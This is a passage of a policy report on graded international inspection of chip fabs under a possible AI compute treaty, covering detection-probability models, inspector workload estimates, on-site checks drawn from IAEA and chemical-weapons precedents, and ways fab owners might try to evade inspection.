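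| Time until the next visit | Work in hand, immersion fab | Work in hand, EUV fab | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 22,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 | none |
| One month | 95,000 | 1.3 million | none |
| Three months | 284,000 | 3.8 million | the first few |
| One year | 1.1 million | 15 million | about three-quarters |

Monthly visits keep the immersion fab just under the threshold. With quarterly visits, it could reach almost three significant quantities of unfinished work, unless the owner can divert only about a third of the scanner time. That limit is plausible for a fab that makes car chips, since it would lack much of the other equipment. A fab that already makes 7 nm chips might be able to divert more, which is one reason to put such fabs in the heavy tier.

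Even with monthly visits, about a dozen significant quantities of unfinished EUV wafers could build up between inspections. The IAEA accepts a similar mismatch for plutonium metal. The mismatch is less dangerous here in one way, because wafers found at a monthly visit still need two more months of processing in a very large and fragile factory, where a loss of power or chemical supplies could stop the work.

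At a fab permitted to make accelerators, the conversion time would shrink to weeks, because the owner could divert finished dies, which need only packaging. Inspectors there would need a continuous count of what leaves the building as well as visits.

*Timely inspection and deterrence* introduced this sort of limit into the mathematics of inspection. It defines a "critical time", the longest a violation can go undetected if the agreement is to meet its purpose. The critical time would be about three months for misuse at a scanner fab and closer to a year for theft of a single scanner.

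### Step 3, illustrative detection probabilities

A timetable also depends on how sure inspectors need to be. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes the mathematical tool for this question, a game between an inspector with limited resources and an inspected party with a reason to cheat. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) works out the simplest case, in which the inspected party gets nothing extra for obeying, gains something by cheating undetected and loses something if caught. Inspections deter cheating when its expected payoff is negative.

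Adding a cost for the attempt itself gives a slightly more general rule. Let v be the gain from an undetected violation, b the loss if inspectors catch it, c the cost of trying and p the probability of detection. Cheating then brings in

$$(1-p)\,v - p\,b - c$$

on average. This is zero or less when

$$p \geq \frac{v - c}{v + b}$$

With b fixed at 1, so that the other quantities are multiples of the penalty, the rule gives these results:

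| Gain v | Cost c | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.2 | none |

The percentages match the IAEA's three common levels for random checks only because the gains were chosen to produce them. The IAEA did not derive its levels from a penalty, and its safeguards glossary calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

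The last row supports requiring only declarations for old tools. If making accelerators on them costs more than the accelerators are worth, inspections aren't needed to deter it. That is surely the case for a fab with only KrF and i-line tools. It is less certain for dry ArF, because a determined state might accept weak chips at an enormous cost, and it would no longer be true if export bans or an agreement made better chips very scarce.

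For the other tiers, a tool's output is a rough guide to the gain. One EUV scanner supports about 13 times the computing power of an immersion scanner, so gains of 9 and 1 are reasonable for the heavy and medium tiers. A car-chip fab that had to buy etching and deposition machines before it could cheat would have a substantial c, which lowers the inspection probability needed.

The weak point is b, because a government that believes advanced AI will decide who dominates the world might put v at a hundred times any sanction it expects. The rule would then require a detection probability of 99%, which no inspectorate could promise. Inspections would still warn other countries, and the value of that warning depends on how much time it gives them. For a violator like that, the three months of step 2 matter more than anything in step 3.

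False alarms raise the requirement slightly. In Avenhaus's second model, inspectors accuse an innocent party with probability α, and that party suffers a loss f. This makes honesty less attractive, so without a cost of trying the requirement rises to (v + fα)/(v + b). If a false accusation does half as much harm to the accused as a true one and happens in 10% of inspections, the 50% in the table becomes 52.5%. The change is small, but false accusations would bother fab owners more than its size implies.

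Avenhaus applied the same reasoning to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Inspectors should check a passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the city's figures roughly fit. He also reports an arms control result that directly supports grading. When inspectors divide their work among several classes of site, they should put more effort where violators gain more by cheating, and expect cheating to be concentrated there. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization* (2016) applies the idea to a centrifuge plant. Its simulation weights the chance of detection by the quantity and quality of the uranium the violator obtains, then searches for the best strategy for each side. A model of a fab could weight by the number and computing power of the dies.

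### From probabilities to visits

These percentages are for the whole violation, but a timetable has to be based on the chance of detection at each visit. A wafer takes three months to make, so a heavy-tier fab gets three monthly visits in that time. If each visit has a 54% chance of finding the violation and the chances are independent, the three together have a 90% chance, since 0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 is about 0.10. In the medium tier, a single quarterly visit has to provide the whole 50%. A heavy-tier visit therefore doesn't have to be much more thorough than a medium-tier one, because the higher probability comes mainly from the extra visits. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because a trick that fools inspectors one month will probably fool them the next.

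Avenhaus also analyses a violator whose gain grows until the violation is detected. A thorough inspection at the end of the year always finds it. If there is no other visit, the penalty must exceed a full year's gain to deter the violation. A perfect visit in the middle of the year halves the penalty needed, because no violation can then go undetected for more than six months. If the visit has only a 50% chance of detecting the violation, the penalty must be at least two-thirds of a year's gain, and the best date for the visit is the end of April.

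If visits are evenly spaced and always detect violations, the longest interval that still deters a violator, as a fraction of a year, is the penalty divided by the yearly gain from violating. Monthly visits deter a violator whose yearly gain is up to 12 times the penalty, and quarterly visits deter one whose gain is up to four times the penalty. The ratio between EUV and immersion output would justify a larger difference in frequency than the threefold one between monthly and quarterly visits.

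If inspections come at fixed intervals, an owner can start a batch the day after a visit. Fixing the number of visits is also a problem. *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2018) models an operator who sees each inspection as it happens and inspectors who must catch a violation within a critical time. In this model, a fixed number of inspections has no deterrent effect if the operator knows the number. A fab owner promised four visits a year, for example, would know after the fourth that no more were coming that year. Fixing only the average number can deter violations, although it may cost more.

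Purely random visits can leave long gaps. If inspectors had a one-in-three chance of visiting an immersion fab each month, they would average four visits a year, but there would be a 30% chance of no visit in a particular three-month period. A whole batch of wafers could pass through unseen in that time. Choosing one random day in each quarter can also leave a long gap, because the first day of one quarter and the last day of the next are almost six months apart.

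A better rule would combine a deadline with random visits. Inspectors would return within 13 weeks of their last visit, so that every wafer was present for at least one inspection. Each quarter, there would also be a chance of, say, one in four that they made an extra unannounced visit. This would add an average of one visit a year, and the owner could never be sure that a given week would pass without an inspection.

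The inspectorate should publish these odds but keep the dates secret. Deterrence works only if the owner knows the risk. Avenhaus shows that an inspector who credibly commits to a strategy in advance can bring about legal behaviour even in the model with false alarms, where an inspector who makes no commitment cannot. Keeping the dates secret also helps, because the penalty needed to deter falls from 50% of a year's gain to about 37% when the violator has to commit before learning the date of the one mid-year visit. Fab owners are partly in that position, because they start wafers three months before the wafers are worth anything.

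### Step 4, illustrative totals

Suppose the world has 30 fabs with EUV, 100 with immersion but no EUV, and 400 with only older tools. These are round numbers invented for a model. Under a flat scheme, inspectors visit every fab monthly for ten person-days, perhaps five inspectors for two days. Under the graded scheme, they keep that routine for the EUV fabs, visit the immersion fabs quarterly for five person-days, and each year spend two person-days at each of 20 randomly chosen older fabs to check that their declarations are true.

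| Fabs | Flat scheme, person-days a year | Graded scheme, person-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with EUV | 30 × 12 × 10 = 3,600 | 30 × 12 × 10 = 3,600 |
| 100 with immersion | 100 × 12 × 10 = 12,000 | 100 × 4 × 5 = 2,000 |
| 400 with older tools only | 400 × 12 × 10 = 48,000 | 20 × 2 = 40 |
| Total | 63,600 | 5,640 |

The graded scheme takes 9% of the flat scheme's effort. If an inspector spends 100 days a year on site, the graded scheme needs 56 inspectors (5,600 days) and the flat scheme needs 636 (63,600 days). IAEA inspectors spent roughly 15,000 calendar days in the field in 2021, covering the whole world's nuclear industry. That count includes travel and rest, so the comparison is loose, but clearly only the graded scheme is feasible. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* similarly makes a rough estimate that direct inspection costs for AI data centres would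 be below or close to those that states already accept for nuclear safeguards, though its estimate doesn't cover fabs.

About 83% of the saving comes from leaving the older fabs alone, and the other 17% from the lighter treatment of immersion fabs. Compared with the flat scheme, the immersion tier therefore hardly matters. For the size of the inspectorate it matters a lot:

| Version of the graded scheme | Person-days a year | Saving against the flat scheme |
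|---|---|---|
| Immersion fabs get only random 5% checks | 3,650 | 94% |
| As above, quarterly visits to immersion fabs | 5,640 | 91% |
| 20 of the 100 immersion fabs move to the heavy tier | 7,640 | 88% |
| 50 of them move | 10,640 | 83% |
| All of them move | 15,640 | 75% |

The flat scheme is also a weak baseline, because nobody would seriously propose spending ten person-days a month at a plant that makes simple chips. Quarterly five-day visits to all 530 fabs would take 10,600 person-days a year. The graded scheme takes 47% fewer, but that saving vanishes if half the immersion fabs belong in the heavy tier. The case for grading then rests on how it distributes the days. Spread evenly, 5,640 person-days would give each fab about 11 a year, while the graded scheme gives an EUV fab 120.

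Even 120 person-days a year is modest beside the IAEA's ceiling for a plutonium plant, which is never below 450. Giving each EUV fab 450 would raise the graded total to 15,540 person-days, about the same as moving every immersion fab to the heavy tier. An inspectorate with enough staff for only one of these would have to choose between daily presence in EUV fabs, which have the machines with the largest output, and monthly visits to immersion fabs, where unexpected production is easier to hide among ordinary chips. The output figures are a reason to choose the EUV fabs, unless their owners already accept continuous monitoring by instruments.

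The 2-day checks of older fabs look negligible at 40 person-days, and as a search for cheats they nearly are. The IAEA's formula for sample sizes makes this precise:

$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/D}\right)$$

Here N is the number of fabs, D the number that are cheating, β the acceptable chance of missing them all and n the number to visit. If one of the 400 fabs is hiding an immersion scanner, inspectors who visit 20 fabs have a 5% chance of visiting that one. If five fabs are cheating, the chance of visiting at least one of them is a little over 20%. Scanners last for decades, so the chance of visiting a cheating fab grows with each year of inspections. After ten years of 20 random visits a year, the chance that inspectors have visited any given fab at least once is 40%.

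Giving every older fab a few hours instead would still be a mistake. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a result for an inspector who divides a fixed effort between two parties. If each extra hour at a site adds more to the chance of detection than the hour before, the inspector should pick one party at random and concentrate on it. If each extra hour adds less, the inspector should spread the effort. In a search for a hidden scanner, each extra hour probably adds more at first, because inspectors in a large plant will find almost nothing until they have seen most of the clean room. At the EUV fabs, each extra hour probably adds less, because the inspectors already know the building and do the most useful checks first.

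The inspectorate could manage a larger sample. To have a 50% chance of visiting one cheating fab within a year, it would need to visit 200 fabs, which would take 400 person-days. That would bring the graded total to 6,000 person-days, an increase of about 6%.

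## What would each level of inspection consist of?

An inspection's frequency is how often inspectors come, and its depth is what they may count, read, measure and copy on site. No agreement sets out what inspectors may do in a chip fab, so the checks described here for the heavy and medium tiers are illustrative. The lightest tier has precedents in the nuclear and chemical treaties.

### Six checks in a heavy-tier fab

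Inspectors would first walk through the clean room with the owner's list of scanners, read each serial number and compare it with the maker's delivery and service records. Counting scanners is quick, as it is for fuel assemblies at a reactor. It would reveal whether a scanner has left or an undeclared one has arrived, but not what the scanners print. Inspectors could also find upgrades by checking the installed options. An owner could swap the serial plates, so inspectors should sometimes check numbers deeper inside the machine, such as the one on its lens.

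Inspectors would then check the fab's design. Nuclear inspectors compare the design a state has submitted with what they find on site, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. This work includes an essential equipment list, which names the items a plant needs to run (IAEA, 2014). A fab owner would submit a floor plan, a list of etching, deposition and measuring machines, and the routes by which wafers can leave for other buildings.

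This can tighten the estimate of maximum output. The ten EUV scanners in the earlier example could finish at most 2,760 wafers a day, but if the fab's etching machines could handle only 1,500, that would be the true limit. Etching machines are easier to buy than scanners, so inspectors would need to hear about new ones early. INFCIRC/66, the set of 1960s rules in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, requires the IAEA to review a significant modification before the work begins. A design check can still miss a fab that sends wafers elsewhere for the steps it seems to lack.

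Exposure logs come closer to showing misuse. A scanner's software records the batch, mask, time and dose of light for each wafer, so inspectors can add up the exposures and compare them with declared production. If a fab declares 1,000 phone-processor wafers a day with 14 EUV layers each, the logs should show about 14,000 EUV exposures a day, plus a few per cent for layers the fab had to strip and print again. If they show 20,000, the other 6,000 are enough for 300 accelerator wafers at 20 exposures each.

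Maintenance records can help expose an owner who edits the logs. Engineers count the light source's pulses because parts wear out. If an owner deleted one exposure in ten, the pulse count would be about 11% higher than the logs implied, and the maker's service engineers might have their own copy of the count. Owners who service their own tools could alter both records. Inspectors could then rely on owners filing records daily to a secure mailbox, as nuclear fuel plants do.

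The logs identify each mask by number but don't show its pattern, so inspectors would also need the mask records to tell which chips the fab was making. A fab can't print an accelerator with the masks for a phone chip. If a mask appears in the logs but not in the fab's library, someone has probably removed it. The size of the chips on a mask also helps distinguish phone chips from accelerators, because a scanner's usual field fits six phone processors the size of the Kirin 9030 but only one 800 mm² accelerator die.

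Inspectors could pick out the largest chips from their outlines on the masks, with the circuits covered. The circuits should stay covered because they contain some of the most valuable secrets of the fab's customers, and INFCIRC/66 already obliges the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial secrets. The method would also flag server processors and network chips, some of which are about as big. It would miss accelerators split into smaller dies.

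The fifth check compares wafers started with chips shipped. Each wafer that enters the fab should end up finished, scrapped or still in progress. Inspectors should also be able to account for the dies cut from finished wafers, but this is harder because only the owner knows the yield. Suppose a fab finishes 1,000 wafers of 60 dies and reports that 40% of the dies work. It should have 24,000 good dies and 36,000 rejects. If 50% actually work, the owner can hide 6,000 good dies, but the fab will have only 30,000 rejects. So inspectors would have to count the rejects and watch the fab destroy them so that nobody could present the same ones twice.

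Identifiers on chips could help inspectors check a fab's reports of scrapped wafers. nacicankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that fabs burn a number into each die before packaging, which typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. Inspectors at a data centre could read this number through the circuit board's test pins. If they found a chip from a wafer that the fab had reported as scrapped, they would know the report was false.

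The article infers that TSMC keeps a full list of these numbers and urges it to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed an entry. The fingerprint would expose later edits, but not chips the fab had left off the list from the start. The article calls that risk somewhat contrived for chips made before governments wanted secret production, but it would be much more plausible once a treaty was in force.

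Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. Inspectors could seal idle scanners and crated parts, but not scanners in use. They could point cameras at the few doors wide enough for a scanner's modules, where the pictures would reveal little about the production process.

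Wafers are easier to smuggle out. They travel in boxes of 25, so the illustrative significant quantity of 26,000 wafers at a 7 nm fab would fill 1,040 boxes. Cameras could record about three of these boxes leaving each day for a year without anyone finding the traffic odd.

Inspectors also have to check many seals in person. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reports that the IAEA's first goal on returning to Iran would be to check whether its seals were intact and whether any material was missing. By then Iran had not told the agency where its highly enriched uranium was or how much had survived the American and Israeli attacks.

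An owner who falsified all these records consistently would need help from many engineers. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective for checking a wide range of claims, including claims about chip production. In a fab, interviews would work best if inspectors chose whom to speak to and the owner's managers were not present.

### The medium tier

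In the illustrative timetable, a visit to an immersion fab that makes ordinary chips takes half as many person-days as one to an EUV fab. The checks would shrink roughly as follows:

| Check | Heavy tier | Medium tier |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners | every one, with its installed options | every one, with its installed options |
| Fab design | full equipment list and wafer routes | changes since the last visit |
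| Logs | all exposures, compared with pulse counts | a random sample of batches |
| Masks | whole library, with die outlines | masks used on the sampled batches |
| Wafers and chips | wafers, good dies, rejects and identifiers | wafers started and finished |
| Seals and cameras | idle scanners and large doors | idle scanners |

The main task at such a fab is to confirm that it isn't using multi-patterning to make advanced chips. The average number of immersion exposures per wafer is too blunt a test, because a small amount of advanced production raises it only slightly. Suppose a fab's ten scanners make 33,000 exposures a day and its 28 nm wafers take ten each (a round number for illustration), so it can finish 3,300 wafers a day. If the owner secretly adds 150 wafers of 7 nm chips a day at 40 exposures each, those use 6,000 exposures and leave room for 2,700 ordinary wafers. The average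 rises from 10 to 11.6, which the owner could blame on reprinted layers or a more complex product. At a 20% yield, 150 wafers a day would produce the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s in a year, or two significant quantities.

The average also understates self-aligned patterning, which makes dense lines from few exposures. The fab's records for such a batch still contain evidence of it, such as extra deposition and etching steps between exposures. Fabs also measure overlay on these layers more often and to tighter limits.

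A stronger test is to look at the wafers. Inspectors would choose boxes at random from the fab's storage racks and ask staff to put a wafer from each under the fab's own electron microscope. In a fab without EUV, any pitch below 72 nm, the limit of a single immersion exposure, means the fab used multi-patterning. 28 nm chips mostly have flat transistors, whereas 7 nm chips have fins. The fab makes those fins early, so almost every unfinished 7 nm wafer would show them.

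In the example, about one wafer in 19 is a 7 nm wafer, so checking 13 random boxes gives about a 50% chance of finding at least one, which is the chance required in the illustrative medium tier. The real chance would be higher because advanced wafers spend longer in the fab, unless the owner had moved the boxes before the visit. Inspectors should therefore draw the sample from the list in the fab's transport system and treat a missing box as a finding in itself.

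A fine pattern doesn't prove a violation, since memory makers use multi-patterning for ordinary chips. But at a fab that has declared only 28 nm logic, fins would have no innocent explanation. Inspectors couldn't use the microscope to identify an accelerator designed for 28 nm. To detect one, medium-tier inspectors could rely only on the die outlines on the sampled masks and the destination of the finished wafers, which would be most useful as evidence if it were a plant that stacks memory on logic.

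### Small quantities protocols

The lightest tier of inspection relies on what owners declare. The IAEA's small quantities protocols are a warning against taking this too far. The agency introduced them in 1971 for states with very little nuclear material and none in a nuclear facility, according to its *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016).

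The original protocol suspended too many safeguards. According to *IAEA Board Seeks Strengthened Safeguards* (2005), the agency could not require or verify an initial report of a state's nuclear material. It also could not ask for a facility's design when the state decided to build it. The state only had to give six months' notice before bringing in nuclear material. A state qualified by having less material than the limits, but the protocol removed the agency's means of checking this. The Arms Control Association notes that some states with small quantities of highly enriched uranium or plutonium also had these protocols.

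By 2005 the protocols were in force in 76 states, according to the IAEA, and the agency's board agreed that they were a weakness in the system. Mohamed ElBaradei, its director general, had offered two remedies: stop approving protocols and ask states to give up the ones they had, or rewrite the text. The board chose to rewrite it. IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) lists three changes:

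- A state with an existing or planned facility can no longer have a protocol.
- Every state must provide an initial report on its nuclear material, and design information as soon as it decides to build a facility.
- The IAEA can carry out inspections again.

The burden has stayed small because a state can combine its reports on stock changes into one a year, and most other procedures remain suspended.

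But the board's decision didn't change the protocols already in force, which each state had to amend individually. In 2024, nineteen years later, 15 states still had the original text, and the IAEA could draw no safeguards conclusion for them. By the end of 2025, 11 still had it, according to El Balad, an Egyptian news site. A light tier for scanners would be just as slow to fix, so it should include reporting and the right to visit from the start.

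### How the Additional Protocol treats machines

The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA adopted in 1997, comes closest to a register of machines. Ordinary safeguards cover nuclear material, so they do not apply to a factory that makes centrifuge parts but holds no uranium. The protocol covers such factories through two annexes.

Annex I lists fifteen activities, including making centrifuge rotor tubes, assembling centrifuges and building hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling radioactive material. A state must describe the scale of operations at each place that carries out one of these activities, and update the description every year. Annex II lists equipment whose export a state must report every quarter, with its identity, quantity, destination and date. The IAEA can ask the importing country to confirm the delivery, and compare the declarations of two governments that may have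 no reason to cover for each other.

Inspectors check these declarations through complementary access, a short visit outside the routine programme. The IAEA's 2014 guide describes visits with 24 hours' notice and visits with two hours' notice or less, which are possible when inspectors are already at a nuclear site. The protocol forbids the agency to check declarations as a matter of routine. The agency may select places to visit at nuclear sites and mines, but it may ask for access to the equipment factories in Annex I only to resolve a question or an inconsistency, normally after the state has had a chance to explain. Inspectors can look around, take samples and read production and shipping records.

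For scanners, the equivalent would be for ASML to report each shipment, the buyer's government to confirm it, and inspectors to visit when the two reports don't match. This is cheap, and it would work well for EUV because there is only one maker. It would work less well where a state makes its own scanners, as China is starting to do, because the seller and the buyer would answer to the same government. Their reports would rarely conflict, so inspectors would also need to make some random visits.

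The IAEA's board can amend the list in either annex on the advice of a group of government experts, and the change takes effect four months later without any state having to sign again. A list of scanners will need the same flexibility. The protocol is voluntary, though. El Balad reports that 138 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had one in force in 2025.

### General chemical plants

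The Chemical Weapons Convention covers plants that are harmless in normal use but that their owners could sometimes convert to weapons production. These include thousands of factories that make ordinary organic chemicals not listed on the treaty's three schedules. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, requires a state to list every site that made more than 200 tonnes of such chemicals in the previous year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a plant making a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Nerve agents contain phosphorus and mustard gas contains sulphur, so the lower threshold applies to the plants whose ordinary chemistry is closest to that of a weapon.

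The declaration is only an outline, giving the site's name, owner, location and main activities, the approximate number of plants, and production within broad ranges such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. The state doesn't have to name each product. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* says officials deal with about 350 organisations a year to collect the information the law requires.

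The OPCW (2025), the organisation that enforces the convention, reported these industry inspections for 2024:

| Class of site | Inspections | Inspector-days | Days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (highest risk) | 11 | 229 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 755 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 98 | 10 |
| General chemical plants | 137 | 1,141 | 8 |

General plants received more than two-thirds of the visits because there are so many of them, but each visit took well under half the effort of one to a Schedule 1 site. If 4,000 general plants are open to inspection, a round figure for illustration, each would be visited on average about once in 29 years. About 3% would be visited each year, close to the 5% of older fabs in the illustrative timetable for scanners.

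Chemical weapons inspectors choose sites partly at random, and the state gets at least five days' notice. The visit normally lasts no more than a day, and its main purpose is to check that the site has none of the Schedule 1 chemicals. Five days is plenty of time to clean out a reaction vessel. The notice would be much less of a problem for scanners, because an owner who had hidden an immersion scanner among old tools would struggle to dismantle and remove it so quickly.

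An owner can convert some chemical plants to make weapon agents by changing the ingredients and the recipe, but changing the masks on an i-line scanner doesn't let it print fine features. The case for a light tier is therefore stronger for old scanners than for general chemical plants, though the OPCW still visits those plants.

### What an owner would declare

Nuclear inventories offer a template. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the listing that a nuclear plant submits, with the type, quantity, location and form of its material and any changes since the last report. She suggests a similar hardware list for data centres, filed in confidence, but rates its feasibility as low because nobody has the authority to demand one. The same obstacle applies to fabs until there is a treaty. A scanner declaration could contain:

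| Item | Use to inspectors |
|---|---|
| Maker, model and serial number | matching with the maker's records |
| Wavelength, aperture, wafers an hour, upgrades | placing the tool in a tier and capping its output |
| Building, owner and operator | finding the tool |
| Condition (working, idle, stored or stripped for parts) | spotting machines that could restart |
| Previous owner and date of arrival | tracing second-hand sales |
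| Yearly wafers, in broad ranges | noticing a plant that changes character |
| Planned purchases, sales and scrapping | acting before a tool moves |

A plant with only older tools would fill this in once a year and report moves as they happened. It wouldn't have to hand over logs, masks or customer names, and inspectors wouldn't install cameras.

Experience with nuclear inspections suggests that a few checks must remain even so. Inspectors need a complete initial list of machines, because they can't notice that a machine is missing if they never knew it existed. They also need the right to walk through any declared plant, whether they pick it at random or because two records disagree. A plant's owner should report the purchase of an immersion scanner when placing the order, because if the owner waited until delivery, the plant could already make better chips by the time its tier changed.

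Scrapping also needs a check, because an owner could declare an old scanner destroyed and then sell it. Similarly, under INFCIRC/66, safeguards on nuclear material that an owner says has been used up end only when the IAEA itself determines that the material has been consumed or has become practically irrecoverable. For a scanner, the maker or an inspector could confirm that the lens was broken up before the machine is removed from the register.

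## Could advanced production move to lightly inspected tools and fabs?

The main objection to graded inspection is that a violator could move accelerator production to a lightly inspected place. Governments would have to publish the tiers, or at least tell each fab its own, so anyone planning to break the agreement could work out where inspectors come least often. Keeping the tiers secret would not help for long, because the owner of a declaration-only plant who has had no visit in five years can guess its tier. How serious the objection is depends on how much time and money the move would take and how likely it is to be discovered.

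Companies already have experience with published thresholds. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a SemiAnalysis report, describes how the Chinese memory maker CXMT came to fall outside one. American export rules covered its most advanced memory process in 2022. A year later, the rules changed how half-pitch was calculated, and the same process fell just outside the limit. CXMT also renamed the process, from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm. The grid of tools and fabs does not depend on process names, but it still has cutoffs, and a violator would look for ways around them.

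### Advanced work in a mature fab

The best-documented case involves two SMIC fabs. Patel and colleagues report that an automated overhead track, which they call a wafer bridge, carries wafers between them. One fab makes advanced logic, including AI chips, and is on the US Entity List, which imposes tougher export controls on named organisations. The other runs what SMIC calls legacy processes. When the report came out in October 2024, that fab could import all foreign tools except a few types, such as EUV scanners, that the controls keep out of China entirely.

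Patel and colleagues suggest, in a rhetorical question, that advanced wafers use the bridge or that the advanced line borrows the other fab's tools. This is an inference, and they publish no production records. They also argue for stricter controls. But an inspectorate would have to plan for the possibility, because a bridge would defeat the main check in the medium tier.

In the earlier example, inspectors who sampled 13 random boxes had about a 50% chance of finding one of the owner's secret 7 nm wafers. With a bridge, the owner could do the etching and deposition in the advanced building and send the wafers across only for their immersion exposures. If each wafer spent a tenth of its time in the mature building, only about one in 180 wafers there would be 7 nm at any moment, and the inspectors' chance of finding one would fall to about 7%.

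Sampling exposures instead of boxes would fix the test. The secret wafers need 6,000 of the fab's 33,000 daily exposures, or 18%, wherever the wafers go afterwards. If inspectors picked 13 exposures at random from the scanner logs and asked for the mask used for each one, they would have about a 93% chance of picking at least one from a 7 nm wafer. This only works if the logs haven't been falsified, so it would be worth adding the comparison with the light source's pulse count to medium-tier visits.

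A simpler reply is to treat connected buildings as one site. Both SMIC buildings would then be in the heavy tier from the first day, because the site makes accelerator logic. But "connected" is hard to define. Patel and colleagues also describe Pengjin, a start-up outside the Entity List that was building a clean room across the street from PXW, an advanced logic maker that is on the list. They believe both firms belong to a network that Huawei controls. No track joins the two buildings, but a van could carry many boxes of wafers between them.

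Patel and colleagues conclude that regulators should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable, since nobody can control how an owner uses a machine once it is in the country. Applying that rule worldwide would put every immersion fab in the heavy tier and nearly triple the effort in the illustrative timetable. A narrower rule could group only fabs that share an owner or are within a few kilometres of each other. Including neighbouring fabs would add little travel, since inspectors would already be visiting the site nearby.

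For an owner with an advanced fab next door, the quickest way to cheat is to make advanced chips in the mature fab. The first chips come out after about three months, and the owner needs no new machines and mainly gives up some output of ordinary chips. The owner of a mature fab without such a neighbour would first have to buy etching, deposition and measuring machines for advanced chips. Under the grid, their arrival moves the site up a tier, so the owner would face monthly visits before making the first advanced wafer.

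### Moving a scanner

A trigger of that kind fails if the machine arrives somewhere else. Patel and colleagues point out that a supplier can deliver a tool to a warehouse, and its owner can later move it into any fab. CNAS also notes that current rules deny the less advanced immersion tools only to particular Chinese companies. Those companies can still use machines they bought before the rules took effect, or illegally get more from firms that are still allowed to buy them.

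An inspectorate could close the warehouse gap by registering each scanner when it leaves the maker, so that it always has a recorded owner and address. Inspectors would then notice a missing machine at the next quarterly count. By the earlier estimate, a stolen immersion scanner needs about three months to start running again and three more to finish its first chips.

The need for regular servicing provides only limited protection. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), yields in Chinese fabs would take 12 to 18 months to degrade without ASML's help. At the output assumed in the timetable, one scanner could make 114,000 to 171,000 H100-equivalents in that time, more than one illustrative significant quantity. Inspection therefore has to rely mainly on the quarterly count.

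EUV scanners are much harder to move. They are as large as a school bus and weigh 180 tonnes, according to Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*. Even so, American officials suspect that one has reached China. Bloomberg first reported this in June 2026, in a story that Hindustan Times also ran as *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it's concerned China may have top chip*. People familiar with the talks said Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had raised the concern with ASML's leaders in a series of meetings.

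Other senior officials, whom Bloomberg did not name, said they had evidence that ASML had sent China special equipment for transporting EUV machines, as well as components that could go into one. They refused to show the evidence and would not say whether they had seen any sign of a complete machine.

ASML denies all of it. After meeting Lutnick in April, it circulated a document in Washington saying that 314 EUV machines were operating worldwide, 26 more were out of service, and none was in China. The document also said that ASML automatically detects any loss of connection to a machine and that customers cannot move one without its help. A spokesperson added that ASML had never shipped China any component "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". The Dutch trade minister said that any investigation would be a matter for customs and that the government had not started one.

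Nothing made public since then seems to have settled the question, so the diversion remains an unproven allegation. Asia Times quotes a Chinese columnist who suggests that officials may have mistaken DUV equipment for EUV, or may have wanted to build support for the MATCH Act, but he offers no evidence either. In November, IO+ still reported that ASML had not shipped EUV machines to China. ASML's denial rests on its own records, and the company has a lot to lose if the denial is wrong.

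Bloomberg describes ASML as "trying to prove a negative", and it is hard to see what evidence the company could offer on its own. But inspectors visiting every EUV fab monthly would account for the 314 working machines within weeks. The other 26 would need more care, because ASML's system presumably can't detect the removal of a machine that was already switched off.

Fab visits would not settle the accusation about components, which may matter more than whole machines. China has built a prototype EUV scanner with the help of parts from older ASML machines found on secondary markets, according to StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*. So a register should keep tracking a scanner's main parts after the scanner stops working, and the check on scrapping should cover the stages and light source as well as the lens.

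### Making many weaker chips

A violator could also avoid advanced processes and make far more chips on an older one. About eight of Nvidia's 12 nm V100 chips match one H100, so a violator would need about 790,000 V100s to reach the illustrative significant quantity of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Making 790,000 chips at 12 nm takes only about 26,000 wafers, assuming 60 large dies per wafer and a 50% yield. A 7 nm fab without EUV would need the same number of wafers to supply the same computing power at a 20% yield, because its lower yield offsets its better chips. Each 12 nm wafer also needs fewer immersion exposures, so the older process could produce more computing power per scanner.

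Inspectors using the fab's microscope would notice 12 nm production in a fab that declares only 28 nm logic, but they would not notice an accelerator designed for 28 nm. Nobody has published reliable performance figures for such a chip. If it had half the performance of a V100 and drew the same power, a violator would need 1.6 million working chips. Those would take about 53,000 wafers, or 16 days of output from a fab that finishes 3,300 wafers a day.

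A violator taking this route would be limited mainly by memory, packaging and electricity, not by wafers. Each chip has to be packaged with memory, and 1.6 million packages a year is over 4,000 a day. Together the chips would draw about 475 megawatts before cooling, compared with 70 for the equivalent number of H100s. Memory, packaging and electricity use are all easier to detect from outside the fab than from inside.

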